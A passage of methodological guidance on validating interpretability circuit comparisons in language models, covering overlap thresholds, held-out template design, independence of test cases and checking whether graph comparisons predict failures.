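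The threshold for calling two circuits the same should come from separate data. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which traces models as they grade texts, provides reference points for edge overlap. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset overlapped by 65–80%, circuits for different but related grading tasks by 24–49%, and random edges by at most 5%. Rewording the instructions left the overlap about as high as between two halves of a dataset, but renaming the labels in the prompt lowered it by 10 to 25 points. With a threshold just above the random level, the circuits for all the related tasks would have counted as the same.

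The held-out prompts should differ from the earlier ones in the ways that real requests will. Yao and colleagues found that their subject-verb circuit kept a sufficiency of 82% with new subjects and 85% with new verbs, but did not generalize to sentences with an adverb before the verb. A test set with new words in old templates would not have revealed this failure. Researchers should therefore reserve some templates for testing and not use them to find the circuit or choose the threshold.

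A test needs many independent cases to establish a low error rate. If a method never wrongly reports a shared mechanism in 300 independent pairs, its true rate of such errors is below 1% with 95% confidence. Three hundred pairs built from ten templates are not independent, and may provide little more information than ten independent pairs.

Finally, the developer should record the model's behavior and output confidence on every held-out prompt. The graph comparison adds nothing to the prediction if, at equal confidence, the model fails at least as often on prompts judged to use the same mechanism as on prompts without that judgment.
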